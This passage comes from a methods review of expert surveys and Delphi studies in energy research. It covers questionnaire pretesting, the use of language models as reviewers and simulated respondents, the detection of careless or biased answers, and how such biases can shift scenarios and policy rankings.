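| Error of the best expert | 5 points | 10 points |

Beiderbeck and colleagues count a projection as agreed if the middle half of the answers spans no more than a quarter of the scale, which is 25 points here. The panel meets this criterion only in the second round, although its forecast is exactly as wrong as in the first. The most accurate individual estimate has got worse, and a modeller who uses the experts' range would no longer test anything above 55 per cent.

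The general rule is:

average squared error of the experts = squared error of the group's average + variance between the experts

Conformity between Delphi rounds reduces only the variance of the experts' estimates. The typical expert gets closer to the truth, but the group's forecast improves only if the average estimate moves closer too.

The same arithmetic applies to desirability bias, which Ecken and colleagues found became smaller over the rounds but did not always disappear. Suppose 30 hopeful experts give a projection a 70 per cent chance and 10 sceptical ones give it 50, for an average of 65. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the gap between the two groups falls from 20 points to 10 and the bias seems smaller, but the average is still 65 per cent and still includes whatever the experts' hopes added to it.

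Disagreement that remains after the feedback can therefore be a useful result. Beiderbeck and colleagues ended their survey after eight weeks without consensus on every statement, and analysed the remaining disagreement rather than continuing until it disappeared. If experts stay divided into two groups, scenario builders could base a scenario on each group's view.

To find out whether the rounds improved a forecast, researchers have to keep the answers from each round and compare them with what happened. ElSabry (2024), who reviewed the accuracy of an Egyptian energy foresight study, recommends planning such checks from the start. As with cost ranges, a single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was right, but if a panel gives 40 projections a 30 per cent chance each, about 12 of them should come true.

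## Testing the questionnaire before it goes out

Testing a draft on a few people will expose faults that its authors can't see. But in a field with perhaps 100 eligible experts, anyone who tests the draft may drop out of the main survey because they already know the questions or don't want to answer them twice.

Setting aside some experts for testing reduces the main survey's precision less than one might expect. Suppose 40 of 100 experts would reply to the main survey and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin of error on the average is then about 6.2 points. It rises to 6.8 points if 7 of the 40 are used for testing instead, and to 7.8 if 15 are. A misunderstood question can easily cause an error larger than these increases.

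### A plan for 100 experts

The team can spare its experts by also testing on outsiders, such as retired engineers and researchers who study another country's energy system.

| Step | Who takes part | Experts used up | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Two survey specialists and an energy researcher from the team's own institute | 0 | Known faults in wording and scales | How respondents actually read the question |
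| Interviews | Three experts and three outsiders | 3 | Misreadings and the reasoning behind answers | How common each problem is |
| Online pilot with follow-up questions | Four experts and eight outsiders | 4 | Misreadings when no interviewer is present | Anything respondents don't notice or won't type out |
| Timed run of the final version | Eight experts | 0 if nothing changes, otherwise up to 8 | Length, software faults, answers bunched at one end | Why people answered as they did |

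Reviewers can use a checklist such as the Question Appraisal System (QAS-99), which asks for 27 yes-or-no judgements about possible faults in each question. In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had three specialists with over 20 years' experience apply it to the same 30 questions. Pairs of specialists agreed on an average of 72 per cent of the judgements. One specialist found about 7 problems per question and another about 11. The problems found in a review are therefore only possible problems, which the interviews can check.

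In a cognitive interview, respondents explain their thinking aloud as they answer, and the interviewer asks follow-up questions, or probes. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, say that detailed conversations of this kind are widely recognised as the best way to check whether respondents understand the questions, but that researchers rarely use them because they take so long. For *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire about lucky discoveries, interviewers asked "Was this question difficult to answer?" when someone paused for a long time. The interviewers deliberately chose people with different levels of education and English. An energy team should instead choose people with different employers and specialisms.

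If a problem affects a share *p* of experts, the chance that at least one of *n* interviewees runs into it is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Six interviews have an 88 per cent chance of catching a problem that affects three in ten experts, but only a 47 per cent chance of catching one that affects one in ten, assuming that affected people reveal the problem when they encounter it. Interviews are also poor at revealing carelessness, because people who have to explain their answers probably think harder than usual.

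The online pilot adds follow-up questions to the questionnaire, a method called web probing. Hadler, Lenzner and colleagues (2022) combined it with interviews in a pretest with 824 participants, reported in *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*. An expert survey cannot recruit that many people for a pretest, but twelve more participants raise the chance of catching the rarer problem from 47 to 85 per cent. Typed answers tend to be short, and nobody can ask respondents what they meant, so the follow-up questions should target whatever the interviews left unclear.

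Follow-up questions slow people down, so the team needs a separate run to time the final version. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) lists other traditional purposes of a pilot, such as checking that answers vary and that planned subgroups will be large enough. A pilot with eight people is too small to check subgroup sizes, but it can show that a "20-minute" questionnaire takes 50 minutes. If the team changes nothing after the pilot, it can count the eight people's answers in the main survey. If it changes one question, it can ask them to answer that question again.

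### One question through the plan

Suppose a team drafts this question: "How much storage will the country need by 2035?" The options are less than 10 gigawatts (GW), 10–19 GW, 20–29 GW, and 30 GW or more. The table shows invented responses at each step.

| Step | Response that exposes a flaw | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Review | "Need it for what? To prevent blackouts, or to waste less wind power?" | Name the purpose |
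| Interview with a battery developer | "Home batteries are most of our business, so 30 or more." | List what counts as storage |
| Interview with a hydrogen researcher | "I'd rather have 10 gigawatts for a week than 30 for two hours. So 10 to 19." | Ask for energy in gigawatt-hours (GWh), not power |
| Online pilot: "What did you assume about wind and solar power?" | Five people assumed that the country would meet its targets, four that it would miss them, and three hadn't thought about it | State the assumption |
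| Timed run | Six of the eight experts tick the highest range | Ask for a number |

The hydrogen researcher's answer would have done the most harm. Ten gigawatts for a week is 1,680 GWh, while 30 GW for two hours is 60 GWh. Someone who wanted the first would have ticked a lower option than someone who wanted the second, despite wanting 28 times as much stored energy, and the error would not have been visible in the data.

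The revised question reads:

> Suppose the country meets its 2035 targets for wind and solar power. How much electricity would its storage have to be able to supply when full, so that the country meets its official reliability standard? Please count home batteries, grid batteries, pumped hydro and hydrogen stored for power plants, but not car batteries. ____ GWh

The revised version is much longer than the draft, but each addition clarifies a point that test respondents had interpreted in different ways. None of the four steps would detect strategic answering, such as battery developers exaggerating the need for storage.

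### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can review a draft questionnaire without drawing on the limited pool of experts. A false alarm takes the team a few minutes to check, and the interviews may still catch flaws the model misses. To justify this use, researchers need to know how many real flaws a model finds and how often it flags sound questions, but not whether it answers as an expert would.

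Language models do well at finding textbook flaws in survey questions. The statistician Sharon Lohr gave Google's Gemini an exercise on a leading question about the film *Citizen Kane* in *AI and Survey Sampling Problems*, and judged its answer much better than the one in her solutions manual. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) reports a larger test with 20 deliberately flawed questions and, for comparison, 7 from the European Social Survey. The best method, a guided simulation of cognitive interviews, found 75 per cent of the known problems with few false alarms. Checking a 20-item questionnaire took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. Results depended heavily on the instructions and the model, and planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

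Roberts and Sturgis's team used ordinary drafts by students instead. On 118 questions, GPT-4 agreed with a specialist on 63 per cent of the checklist judgements, about as often as the students did (64 per cent). A reviewer who never objected to anything would have scored 55 per cent, because the specialist saw a problem in only 45 per cent of the judgements. GPT-4 flagged 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the specialist 12.1.

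GPT-4 was especially weak at spotting problems with sensitive topics and socially desirable answers, but a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much better. On the 30 questions that all three specialists reviewed, GPT-4 flagged 10 per cent of the possible problems of this kind, Claude flagged 31 per cent, and the specialists flagged 39 per cent on average. Claude agreed with the specialists on 70 per cent of these judgements, and the specialists agreed with one another on 74 per cent. A team can therefore reasonably run its draft through a current model before the human review, though none of these studies tested questions written for energy experts.

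### Simulated members of the public

Using a model to estimate people's answers requires much stronger evidence, because the model's errors go directly into the result. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models react to question wording as people do. The researchers gave nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to change people's answers, such as the order of the options or a missing midpoint. Others differed only in typing errors, which people mostly ignore.

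No language model matched the human pattern for all five biases tested, and typing errors significantly changed every model's responses. Llama 2 70b came closest to the human pattern. That pattern came from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Since order and wording effects vary between surveys, some of the mismatches may reflect differences between the surveys rather than flaws in the models. The models are also long out of date.

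Later researchers compared models with real answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, gave three models 5,441 invented profiles of Americans and ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. For the nine questions with a socially desirable answer, they calculated:

desirability gap = desirability score of the model's answers − desirability score of people's answers

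For a question with distinct options, the score is the share who choose the desirable one, so a gap of 0.2 means the model chose it 20 percentage points more often than people did. The average gap was 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. People may also have given overly desirable answers, in which case the models were even further from the truth. The desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so part of the gap may reflect political leaning.

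Chapala and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompts. Asking in neutral terms what "this respondent" would think reduced the average size of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini but increased it for Llama-3.1-70B. Adding a preamble that promised nobody would judge the answers increased the average size of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini by 0.065. Survey researchers use such promises to make people more candid, so a team that tested its confidentiality statement only on a model might discard one that works on people.

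Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled out that GPT-4.1 had memorised the survey results. They registered its predictions for 22 questions in July 2026, before the survey of Baltimore residents began. The model simulated each of 1,271 people from the previous year's survey, using their background and answers to 258 questions. The researchers then compared its predictions with the answers of 1,161 residents.

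| What the model had to rank the 22 questions by | Rank correlation with real answers (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 |

The last figure is better than it looks, because two random halves of the real respondents correlated at only 0.35. But even where the rankings were good, some predicted percentages were far off. The model predicted that 85 per cent of people walked a few times a week, when 16 per cent did. It also predicted that 4 per cent would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, when 56 per cent said so. An energy team could use such a simulation to find questions that nearly everyone will answer at one end of the scale, but not to estimate how many experts will tick "outside my expertise". The team would also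 rarely have 258 earlier answers from each expert.

### Simulated experts

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were keen to know whether models could stand in for experts, who are scarce and expensive, though some worried about the lack of validation. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) directly compared language models with computer security professionals. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini Flash, each simulated six real professionals ten times. The models' answers had little in common with the professionals' and clustered around moderate, textbook positions. This is weak evidence of how far off the models were, because there were only six professionals and they often disagreed among themselves. The models also failed to follow changes in a much larger annual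 industry survey between 2017 and 2025.

Giving a model several expert roles may not produce several independent judgements. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) reports that simulated people from different backgrounds expressed plausibly different preferences, but that those simulated by GPT-5 showed no detectable differences when solving multi-step problems. Estimating the cost of a power plant in 2040 is closer to solving a problem than to stating a preference. Models also learn about experts largely from published text, so even a perfect imitation might reproduce an engineer's optimistic public forecast instead of the private belief the survey is meant to measure.

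In energy research, *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* goes furthest, replacing human panels at three stages of building a scenario for Germany up to 2050. A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulates all the participants:

- Five experts choose 15 factors, such as policy stringency and the role of hydrogen, with three possible states each. They score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3.
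- Ten stakeholders, such as industry and civil society, weigh criteria and select one of the pathways that a computer generates from these scores.
- Three modelling specialists turn the pathway into numbers, such as carbon prices.

Fifteen factors with three states each require 1,890 scores (15 × 14 × 9), more than most human panels would be willing to give.

The paper provides more than 250,000 words of simulated discussion for readers to inspect, and the researchers added random shocks to the scores to see which scenarios remained consistent. Neither check shows that real experts would have given similar scores. The transcripts contain the model's stated reasons, which can be persuasive and still lead to a wrong score. Random shocks cannot reveal a systematic error, such as a tendency to overrate the influence of policy. The simulated panel was also instructed to prefer a net-zero pathway,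 so its choice of one is not evidence of what stakeholders want.

The researchers present the work as a proof of concept and allow human experts to step in at any stage. For a stronger test, a team could register all 1,890 of the model's scores, then ask a dozen experts to independently give their own scores for 100 of them, chosen at random. If the model's scores differ from the experts' average by no more than a typical expert's do, and aren't consistently higher or lower, the team has some reason to use the model for the other 1,790. The team would have to repeat the test for each new model. If it wanted to report how much experts disagree, it would also have to compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the experts' answers.

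## Detecting and adjusting for bias in the collected answers

Some answers will be biased even if the questionnaire is well tested. GESIS warns in a tutorial that poor response behaviour can distort results even from established scales, and advises researchers to check the quality of the answers before analysing them. Researchers should decide which checks to run, and how to act on each result, before they see the data. Otherwise they could try several ways of removing suspicious respondents and keep the one that gives the result they hoped for.

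Comparing answers across randomised versions and opposite statements is a sensible first step because it can show that a result is biased, whereas odd patterns in one person's answers only raise a suspicion.

### What a split ballot can detect in a small panel

Suppose 100 experts answer a yes-or-no question. Half of them see one wording and half see another, and about 50 per cent say yes. The standard error of the difference between the versions is:

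√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The observed difference has to be about 20 points to be statistically significant. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the usual target, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors, or about 28 points.

| True effect of the wording | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% |
| 10 points | 17% |
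| 20 points | 52% |
| 28 points | 80% |

The average effects in large experiments on the public were much smaller than 28 points, at roughly 5 to 15 points for acquiescence and 2 to 3 points for the order of answer options.

A non-significant result is weak evidence that the wording made no difference. Suppose the team initially thinks no effect and a 10-point effect are equally likely. It would get a non-significant result 95 per cent of the time if there were no effect, and 83 per cent of the time if the effect were 10 points. After such a result, the probability of no effect rises only from 50 to 53 per cent.

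Significant results from small panels tend to exaggerate the true effect. If an estimate must reach about 20 points to be significant and the true effect is 10 points, every significant estimate will be at least about twice the true effect. A team that compares versions of 20 questions should also expect about one significant difference by chance. It is better to publish every difference with its confidence interval. For example, an observed difference of 8 points would have an interval from −12 to 28, which shows readers how little the test ruled out.

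Detecting a 10-point effect with 80 per cent power takes about 390 experts per version. Few energy topics have that many, but eight teams with 100 experts each could run the same experiment and pool the results. A single team of 100 experts could instead estimate the average effect across 20 statements by reversing a random half of them for each respondent. If the errors on different statements were independent, the standard error would fall from 10 points for one statement to about 2.2 for the average, and the team could detect an average effect of about 6 points. The same people answer all the statements, so the real standard error would be somewhat larger. The average effect can't be used to correct the answers to any particular statement.

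### Opposite statements and response styles

When everyone rates statements on both sides of an issue, the team can also look for bias within each person's answers. The table shows how three invented respondents rated six statements about carbon pricing from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Three of the statements are in favour of a higher carbon price and three are against it.

| | Economist | Consultant | Grid planner |
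|---|---|---|---|
| A higher carbon price would speed up investment in clean power (for) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| A higher carbon price would do little to cut emissions (against) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The government should raise the carbon price (for) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| The carbon price is already too high (against) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Industry can cope with a higher carbon price (for) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| A higher carbon price would drive factories abroad (against) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
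| **Agreement:** share of 4s and 5s | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| **Extreme answers:** share of 1s and 5s | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| **Midpoints:** share of 3s | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Variation:** standard deviation of the answers | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Support for a higher carbon price** | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The four measures of response style use the answers as given. To calculate support, the team reverses the answers to the three statements against a higher price by subtracting each from 6, then averages the answers to all six statements.

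The consultant strongly agrees that the government should raise the carbon price but also agrees that the price is already too high. The consultant scores 3.2 on the balanced set of statements, but would have scored 4.3 and been counted as a firm supporter if the survey had included only the three favourable ones.

The economist's answers are as extreme as possible but perfectly consistent, and the economist may feel strongly about carbon pricing. *Response biases*, by Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, describes a way to separate style from opinion by measuring style with items unrelated to the topic or to each other. If the economist also chose the ends of the scale on unrelated subjects, a preference for extreme answers would be a better explanation. One recommendation is to use 14 such items for each measure, which is a lot to ask of busy experts. A team could instead count extreme answers across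 all the technologies in its questionnaire, but someone with strong views on energy would still look biased.

### Sincere people who give identical answers

The grid planner might be undecided about carbon pricing or might not have read the statements. Researchers often delete such respondents, but Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, show that careful people can give identical answers too. They simulated surveys of 1,000 respondents, all of whom answered carefully. Each respondent formed a private answer to each of five statements about life satisfaction:

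private answer = validity × true position + random error

The respondent then chose the matching option on a six-point scale. With realistic values for validity and error, 7 per cent of respondents gave the same answer to all five statements, compared with 16 per cent when validity was higher and random error lower. Better questions on the same subject draw more similar answers, so a rise in identical answers can mean that the questionnaire has improved.

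All five statements pointed in the same direction. When Reuning and Plutzer reversed one of them, the share of identical answers fell from 7.3 to 0.14 per cent, because a satisfied person now had to disagree with the reversed statement. Identical answers are therefore much more suspicious when the statements point in both directions, except at the midpoint. Someone whose true position is in the middle can sincerely choose "neither" for every statement, so the planner's answers remain ambiguous.

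Deleting these respondents can do more harm than keeping them. In the simulated data, deletion weakened the estimated link between past discrimination and life satisfaction by 13 per cent, and by 24 per cent for the highest-quality questions. The simulation included only careful respondents, so it cannot show how many such respondents are careful in real surveys. But a team that automatically deleted respondents who gave identical answers to a set of questions about wind power could lose the strongest supporters and opponents of wind power and understate how far apart the two groups are.

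When experts rate a technology on several criteria, their overall opinion of it may influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, someone who likes nuclear power may rate it highly on cost, safety and local jobs without thinking about each. High correlations between the ratings could be a sign of a halo effect, or the technology might really do well on all three. Wetzel and colleagues suggest including items that should be unrelated to the rest. If the ratings of those items also correlate with the others, a halo effect is likely. Asking about the cost of every technology before moving on to safety may reduce the problem.

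### Speed and missing answers

Leiner (2019), in *Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird*, tested how well different warning signs identify careless respondents. He asked some members of a German academic survey panel to answer carelessly and had others complete the same questionnaires normally. In a survey of employees about communication at work, speed identified 86 per cent of the careless respondents, low variation within grids 57 per cent, and missing answers 43 per cent. Guessing would have identified 31 per cent.

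Leiner recommends a speed index that compares each respondent with the typical one, page by page:

page speed = median time for the page ÷ respondent's time for the page

The index is the average page speed across all pages, with speeds above 3 counted as 3 so that one skipped page doesn't dominate. Suppose the median times for three pages are 60, 40 and 90 seconds, and an expert takes 30, 30 and 20 seconds. The page speeds are 2, 1.3 and 4.5, the last of which counts as 3. The average is 2.1, just above the value of 2 at which Leiner considers a questionnaire particularly suspicious.

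Experts may answer quickly because they already know the answer. Leiner warns against using speed to detect careless responses when questions ask for facts or knowledge, as much of an energy survey does. For example, an engineer who estimated offshore wind costs for a client last week may need only seconds to do it again.

If few respondents are careless, even a good indicator will flag mostly careful ones. In the survey of employees, the cut-off that flagged 86 per cent of the careless respondents also flagged about 6 per cent of the careful ones. In a panel of 100 experts of whom 5 are careless, it would flag about 4 of those 5 and about 6 of the other 95. Leiner's stricter value of 2 should flag fewer careful respondents but will also miss more careless ones.

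Trick questions detected careless respondents better than response speed did in the one survey that included them. Three absurd statements, such as "My supervisor was born on February 30th", identified 92 per cent of the careless respondents. In a small field, however, a professor may take offence at such a statement and decline the next invitation.

None of these signs reliably identified people Leiner had told to give false answers. A lobbyist who answers strategically will probably take enough time, vary the answers and leave nothing blank.

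Missing answers are hard to interpret in an expert survey, because conscientious people may skip questions outside their field. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) cites research suggesting that politicians are hard to recruit but skip fewer questions than the public once they take part. If energy experts are similar, counting missing answers by question is more useful than counting them by person, because a question that a third of the panel skips is probably flawed.

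### Combining the signs in an index

Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, add up four signs of satisficing, each scored from 0 to 1. The example is invented.

| Sign | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Questions left unfinished ÷ all questions | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.20 |
| Identical answers | Grids with identical answers ÷ grids seen | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
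| Skipped questions | Questions left blank ÷ questions seen | 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05 |
| Rushing | Fastest respondent's time per question ÷ this respondent's time (0 for anyone at or below the most common pace) | 4 s ÷ 8 s = 0.50 |
| Satisficing index | Sum | 1.25 |

The index was tested on 20,952 students in Lithuania and 755 at a selective American university. Among the Lithuanian students with the highest scores, 76 per cent reported a perfect average grade, compared with 2.4 per cent of those who scored zero. In the American survey, the correlation between satisfaction with one's degree subject and self-reported growth in interpersonal skills was close to zero (−0.06) among students who scored zero, but 0.42 among those with the highest scores. Careless answers, especially identical ones, also made most scales look more reliable, so high reliability does not prove that the data are good.

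The index has some weaknesses. One person who clicks through the survey in seconds lowers everyone else's rushing score. People who quit early have fewer chances to skip questions, so two respondents who make equally little effort can get different totals. Barge and Gehlbach use the index to compare results between groups of respondents, which is safer than using it to decide whose answers to delete. If the least careful quarter of an energy panel answers much like everyone else, carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

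### Why a correction by type of respondent is risky

*Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* gives little reason to expect that certain kinds of people always show the same bias, so it would be hard to justify subtracting a standard amount from, say, every engineer's answers. The paper examined ten surveys of the same Dutch panel, with about 6,700 members of the public, and eight behaviours, including agreement, extreme answers and identical answers in grids. Six age groups and six levels of education gave 96 combinations of group and behaviour. In only 7 of these, the group differed from everyone else in the same direction in more than half of the surveys, and in none did it do so in more than three-quarters. Some groups showed more of a behaviour in one survey and less of it in another. An earlier version of the paper also covered gender, income, occupation and origin,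 and again found no consistent pattern.

Across all the surveys combined, university graduates agreed more than other respondents. But the researchers counted every answer from "somewhat agree" upwards as acquiescence, along with answers such as "satisfied" and "yes", so graduates may have had more to be satisfied about. Counting sincere answers as acquiescence could also help explain why the behaviours were inconsistent, since sincere opinions differ from one topic to the next.

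Individuals seem to be more consistent in how they respond than groups are. *Investigating Response Patterns across Surveys* (2020) found signs that people who answer quickly, answer slowly or refuse to answer in one survey tend to do the same in others. Wetzel and colleagues cite evidence that people's tendencies to agree and to choose extreme answers are fairly stable over periods of up to eight years. In one study they cite, background characteristics such as age and education explained only 1 to 8 per cent of the variation in response styles. A correction should therefore be based on how each respondent used the scale in the survey itself, not on their profession or degree.

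### Four ways to adjust the answers

| Adjustment | What it assumes | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score balanced statements together | The tendency to agree raises answers to both kinds of statement equally | Equal numbers of statements for and against, rated by everyone | People misread negative statements, or the statements are not real opposites |
| Centre each respondent's answers | Respondents' true averages are the same, so differences between their averages are only style | Many items on the same scale, ideally on varied subjects | Some people really do support everything more than others |
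| Model a common agreement factor | Each person's tendency to agree affects all statements equally and is unrelated to their opinion | A balanced set and usually a few hundred respondents | The panel is small, or supporters are also more inclined to agree |
| Use example cases | Everyone understands the cases in the same way and rates them by the same standard as their own situation | Two or three short descriptions that everyone rates | People read the cases differently or exaggerate only their own situation |

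Scoring balanced statements together reduced the consultant's support score from 4.3 to 3.2. This removes the effect of automatic agreement but doesn't reveal the consultant's opinion, because someone who agrees with everything scores near the midpoint whatever they think. When the result is a percentage of the panel, the two-statement correction works similarly.

Centring means subtracting each person's average from all their answers. Suppose one expert rates public funding for wind, solar, nuclear power and hydrogen at 7, 6, 6 and 5 out of 7, and another gives 4, 3, 3 and 2. After centring, both have scores of +1, 0, 0 and −1. This helps if the team wants to know which technology experts would put first, but it removes the information needed to tell whether they favour more spending overall. Centring also creates negative correlations, because a higher score for one technology must be offset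 by lower scores for others.

A model with a common agreement factor splits each answer into parts:

answer to a statement in favour = 3 + support + tendency to agree + error

answer to a statement against = 3 − support + tendency to agree + error

The consultant's average is 4.33 on the statements in favour and 4 on those against. Ignoring the error, half the difference between these averages gives a support of 0.17, and half their sum minus 3 gives a tendency to agree of 1.17. On the original scale, the support is 3.17, the same as the balanced score. The full model estimates both quantities for all respondents together and, unlike simple scoring, can give more weight to statements that measure support better. With only the statements in favour, the model could not separate support from the tendency to agree, because any two numbers that add up to 1.33 would fit the consultant's average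 of 4.33.

Researchers use example cases, called anchoring vignettes, to learn how each person uses a rating scale. Suppose two wind developers both rate the grid connection delays in their region at 4 on a scale from 1 ("no problem") to 5 ("very serious"). The team also asks them to rate a project that waits 18 months and one that waits four years. One developer rates these at 3 and 5, and the other at 4 and 5. The first developer's own delays fall between the two cases, while the second's are comparable to the 18-month wait, so the first region has the worse delays. But a developer who exaggerates local delays to impress a ministry, and rates the example cases honestly, will still appear to have a worse problem.

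Wetzel and colleagues note that nobody had comprehensively compared how well the various corrections for response styles work. They cite a simulation in which correcting for a preference for extreme answers did not much improve estimates of people's true positions. It is usually best to publish the original and adjusted results together, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of method.

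Social desirability bias is harder to correct. Psychologists try to measure it with questionnaires that include items such as "I always pick up my litter on the street", but high scorers may really be considerate people, since their spouses and acquaintances also describe them more favourably. Adjusting for the score could therefore remove real differences. A more promising method is to ask people how well they know a list of things, about a fifth of which don't exist. An energy team could add an invented storage technology to its knowledge ratings and treat with caution the ratings of anyone who claims to work on it. This detects exaggerated knowledge but not exaggerated support for a policy.

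### How large a bias would reverse the finding?

When researchers can't measure a bias well enough to correct it, they can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 62 of 100 experts say they support a higher carbon price. The majority disappears if bias raised support by at least 12 points.

The team can compare this figure with biases that other researchers have measured. Cruz and colleagues found gaps of 5 to 12 points between opposite wordings. If the error splits evenly, acquiescence accounts for 2.5 to 6 points in each version. Acquiescence of that size could not reverse the majority by itself, although the figures come from the public and may not apply to experts. But several biases together could reverse it. If acquiescence contributed 6 points, nonresponse 4 and the wish for approval 3, the total of 13 would be enough.

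The estimate is also subject to random error. If the 100 experts are a sample from a much larger field, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. A bias of just 2.5 points would then lower the bottom of the interval to 50, and the team could no longer be confident that most experts support the measure.

The same approach works for suspicious respondents. Suppose the team has flagged 10 of the 100 experts, 8 of whom support the higher price. Without them, support is 54 out of 90, or 60 per cent. If all ten were opponents, it would be 54 per cent, and if all ten were supporters, 64 per cent. A majority supports the higher price in every case, so the team doesn't have to decide who was careless. But if the threshold for consensus were 60 per cent, the result would depend on how the team treated those ten answers.

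When comparing groups, only the difference in their bias matters. If 70 per cent of wind developers and 55 per cent of grid operators support a reform, bias explains the whole gap only if it raised the developers' figure by 15 points more than the operators'. Such a difference is more plausible if the reform would pay developers a subsidy than if it would affect both groups equally.

Averages of amounts of money can be much more sensitive to a few exaggerated answers. Suppose 20 stakeholders recommend an average subsidy of €80 per megawatt-hour, and a planned project is viable only above €60. If four of them each overstated their answer by €100, they would account for the whole €20 margin. Alongside the average, the team should report how many overstatements of that size would account for the margin, as well as the median, which they usually change much less.

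## How biased answers change scenarios and policy findings

Policymakers usually see only what researchers produce from survey answers, such as a statement that experts agree, a scenario, a ranking of technologies or a chart of who supports what. Each of these depends on a different feature of the answers, so a bias that is harmless in one can determine the result of another.

| From answer to advice | Biases that matter most | What they mainly shift |
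|---|---|---|
| The share who agree becomes a "consensus" | Acquiescence, vague wording, conformity between Delphi rounds | Acquiescence shifts the average, while vague wording and conformity narrow the spread |
| Cost ranges become model inputs | Overconfidence, anchoring | Overconfidence narrows the spread, and anchoring mainly shifts the average |
| Importance ratings become weights | Response styles, social desirability bias, strategic answering | The ranking of the options |
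| Stated positions become a map of allies and opponents | Strategic answering, social desirability bias, confusion over whose view the question asks for | The distance between the groups |

A claim of consensus depends only on whether the result passes a threshold, so a few points of acquiescence bias can change the claim only when the result is close to that threshold.

A biased cost range can distort a model's results even when the middle estimate is right. Suppose a model includes new offshore wind farms only if they cost less than €45 per megawatt-hour, and the experts' P10, P50 and P90 are €40, €60 and €80. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, the chance of a cost below €45 is 17 per cent. If overconfidence halves the range, to €50–70, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and the modeller may leave the wind-heavy scenario out of the report. If anchoring instead raises all three original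 figures by €10, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Using only the P50 would avoid the effect of overconfidence but not of anchoring.

Exaggerated answers can distort a map of stakeholders' positions without changing the average. Suppose three associations privately rate a carbon price at 4 out of 5, and three others rate it at 2. If each exaggerates by a point to improve its bargaining position, the map shows the two groups at 5 and 1. The average is still 3, but the gap has doubled, and a ministry might decide that compromise is not worth seeking. If the critics instead give a milder answer to please the researchers, the ministry may be surprised by their resistance later. The Swiss organisations that rated policies more favourably in a confidential survey than in public would appear at different points on the map depending on which source the researchers used.

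### How ten points of weight reverse a ranking

Planners often compare options by scoring each one on several criteria, weighting the scores by importance and adding them up. With two criteria, and *w* as the weight on emissions, the calculation is:

total = w × emissions score + (1 − w) × cost score

Higher scores are better, so a high cost score means a cheap option.

| | Emissions score | Cost score | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.4 |
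|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Option B | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

If stakeholders give emissions a weight of 0.4 but the survey overstates it by 0.1, the wrong option ranks first. Even an overstatement of 0.03 would be enough, because the two options tie at a weight of 3/7, or about 0.429.

A response habit that affects every rating equally can also change the ranking of the options. Suppose stakeholders would otherwise rate emissions at 4 out of 10 and cost at 6, and the team divides each rating by the sum of the two to get weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the stakeholders tend to use the top of the scale and add 3 points to both ratings, the ratings become 7 and 9. The weight on emissions rises to 0.44, and option A wins by 6.19 to 6.13.

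The list of criteria also affects the weights. Respondents who consider all criteria equally important give emissions a weight of 0.5 when there are two criteria, and option A wins. If the team splits cost into construction cost and running cost, and each option keeps its original cost score on both, the weight on emissions falls to a third and B wins by 6.3 to 5.7.

Asking respondents about the actual trade-off is safer. Option A is 4 points better on emissions and option B is 3 points better on cost, so the ranking depends on which advantage people value more. A team can describe both advantages in tonnes and euros and ask respondents to choose. It should also publish the weight at which the options tie, so that readers can judge whether a plausible bias would reverse the result.

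### Four published surveys

Researchers have demonstrated a bias if they have measured it, for instance with a split-ballot experiment or a check against records. A survey is only exposed to a bias if its design could have introduced the bias but nobody has measured whether it did. Four published energy surveys, which together cover most of these routes to policy advice, are mainly examples of exposure.

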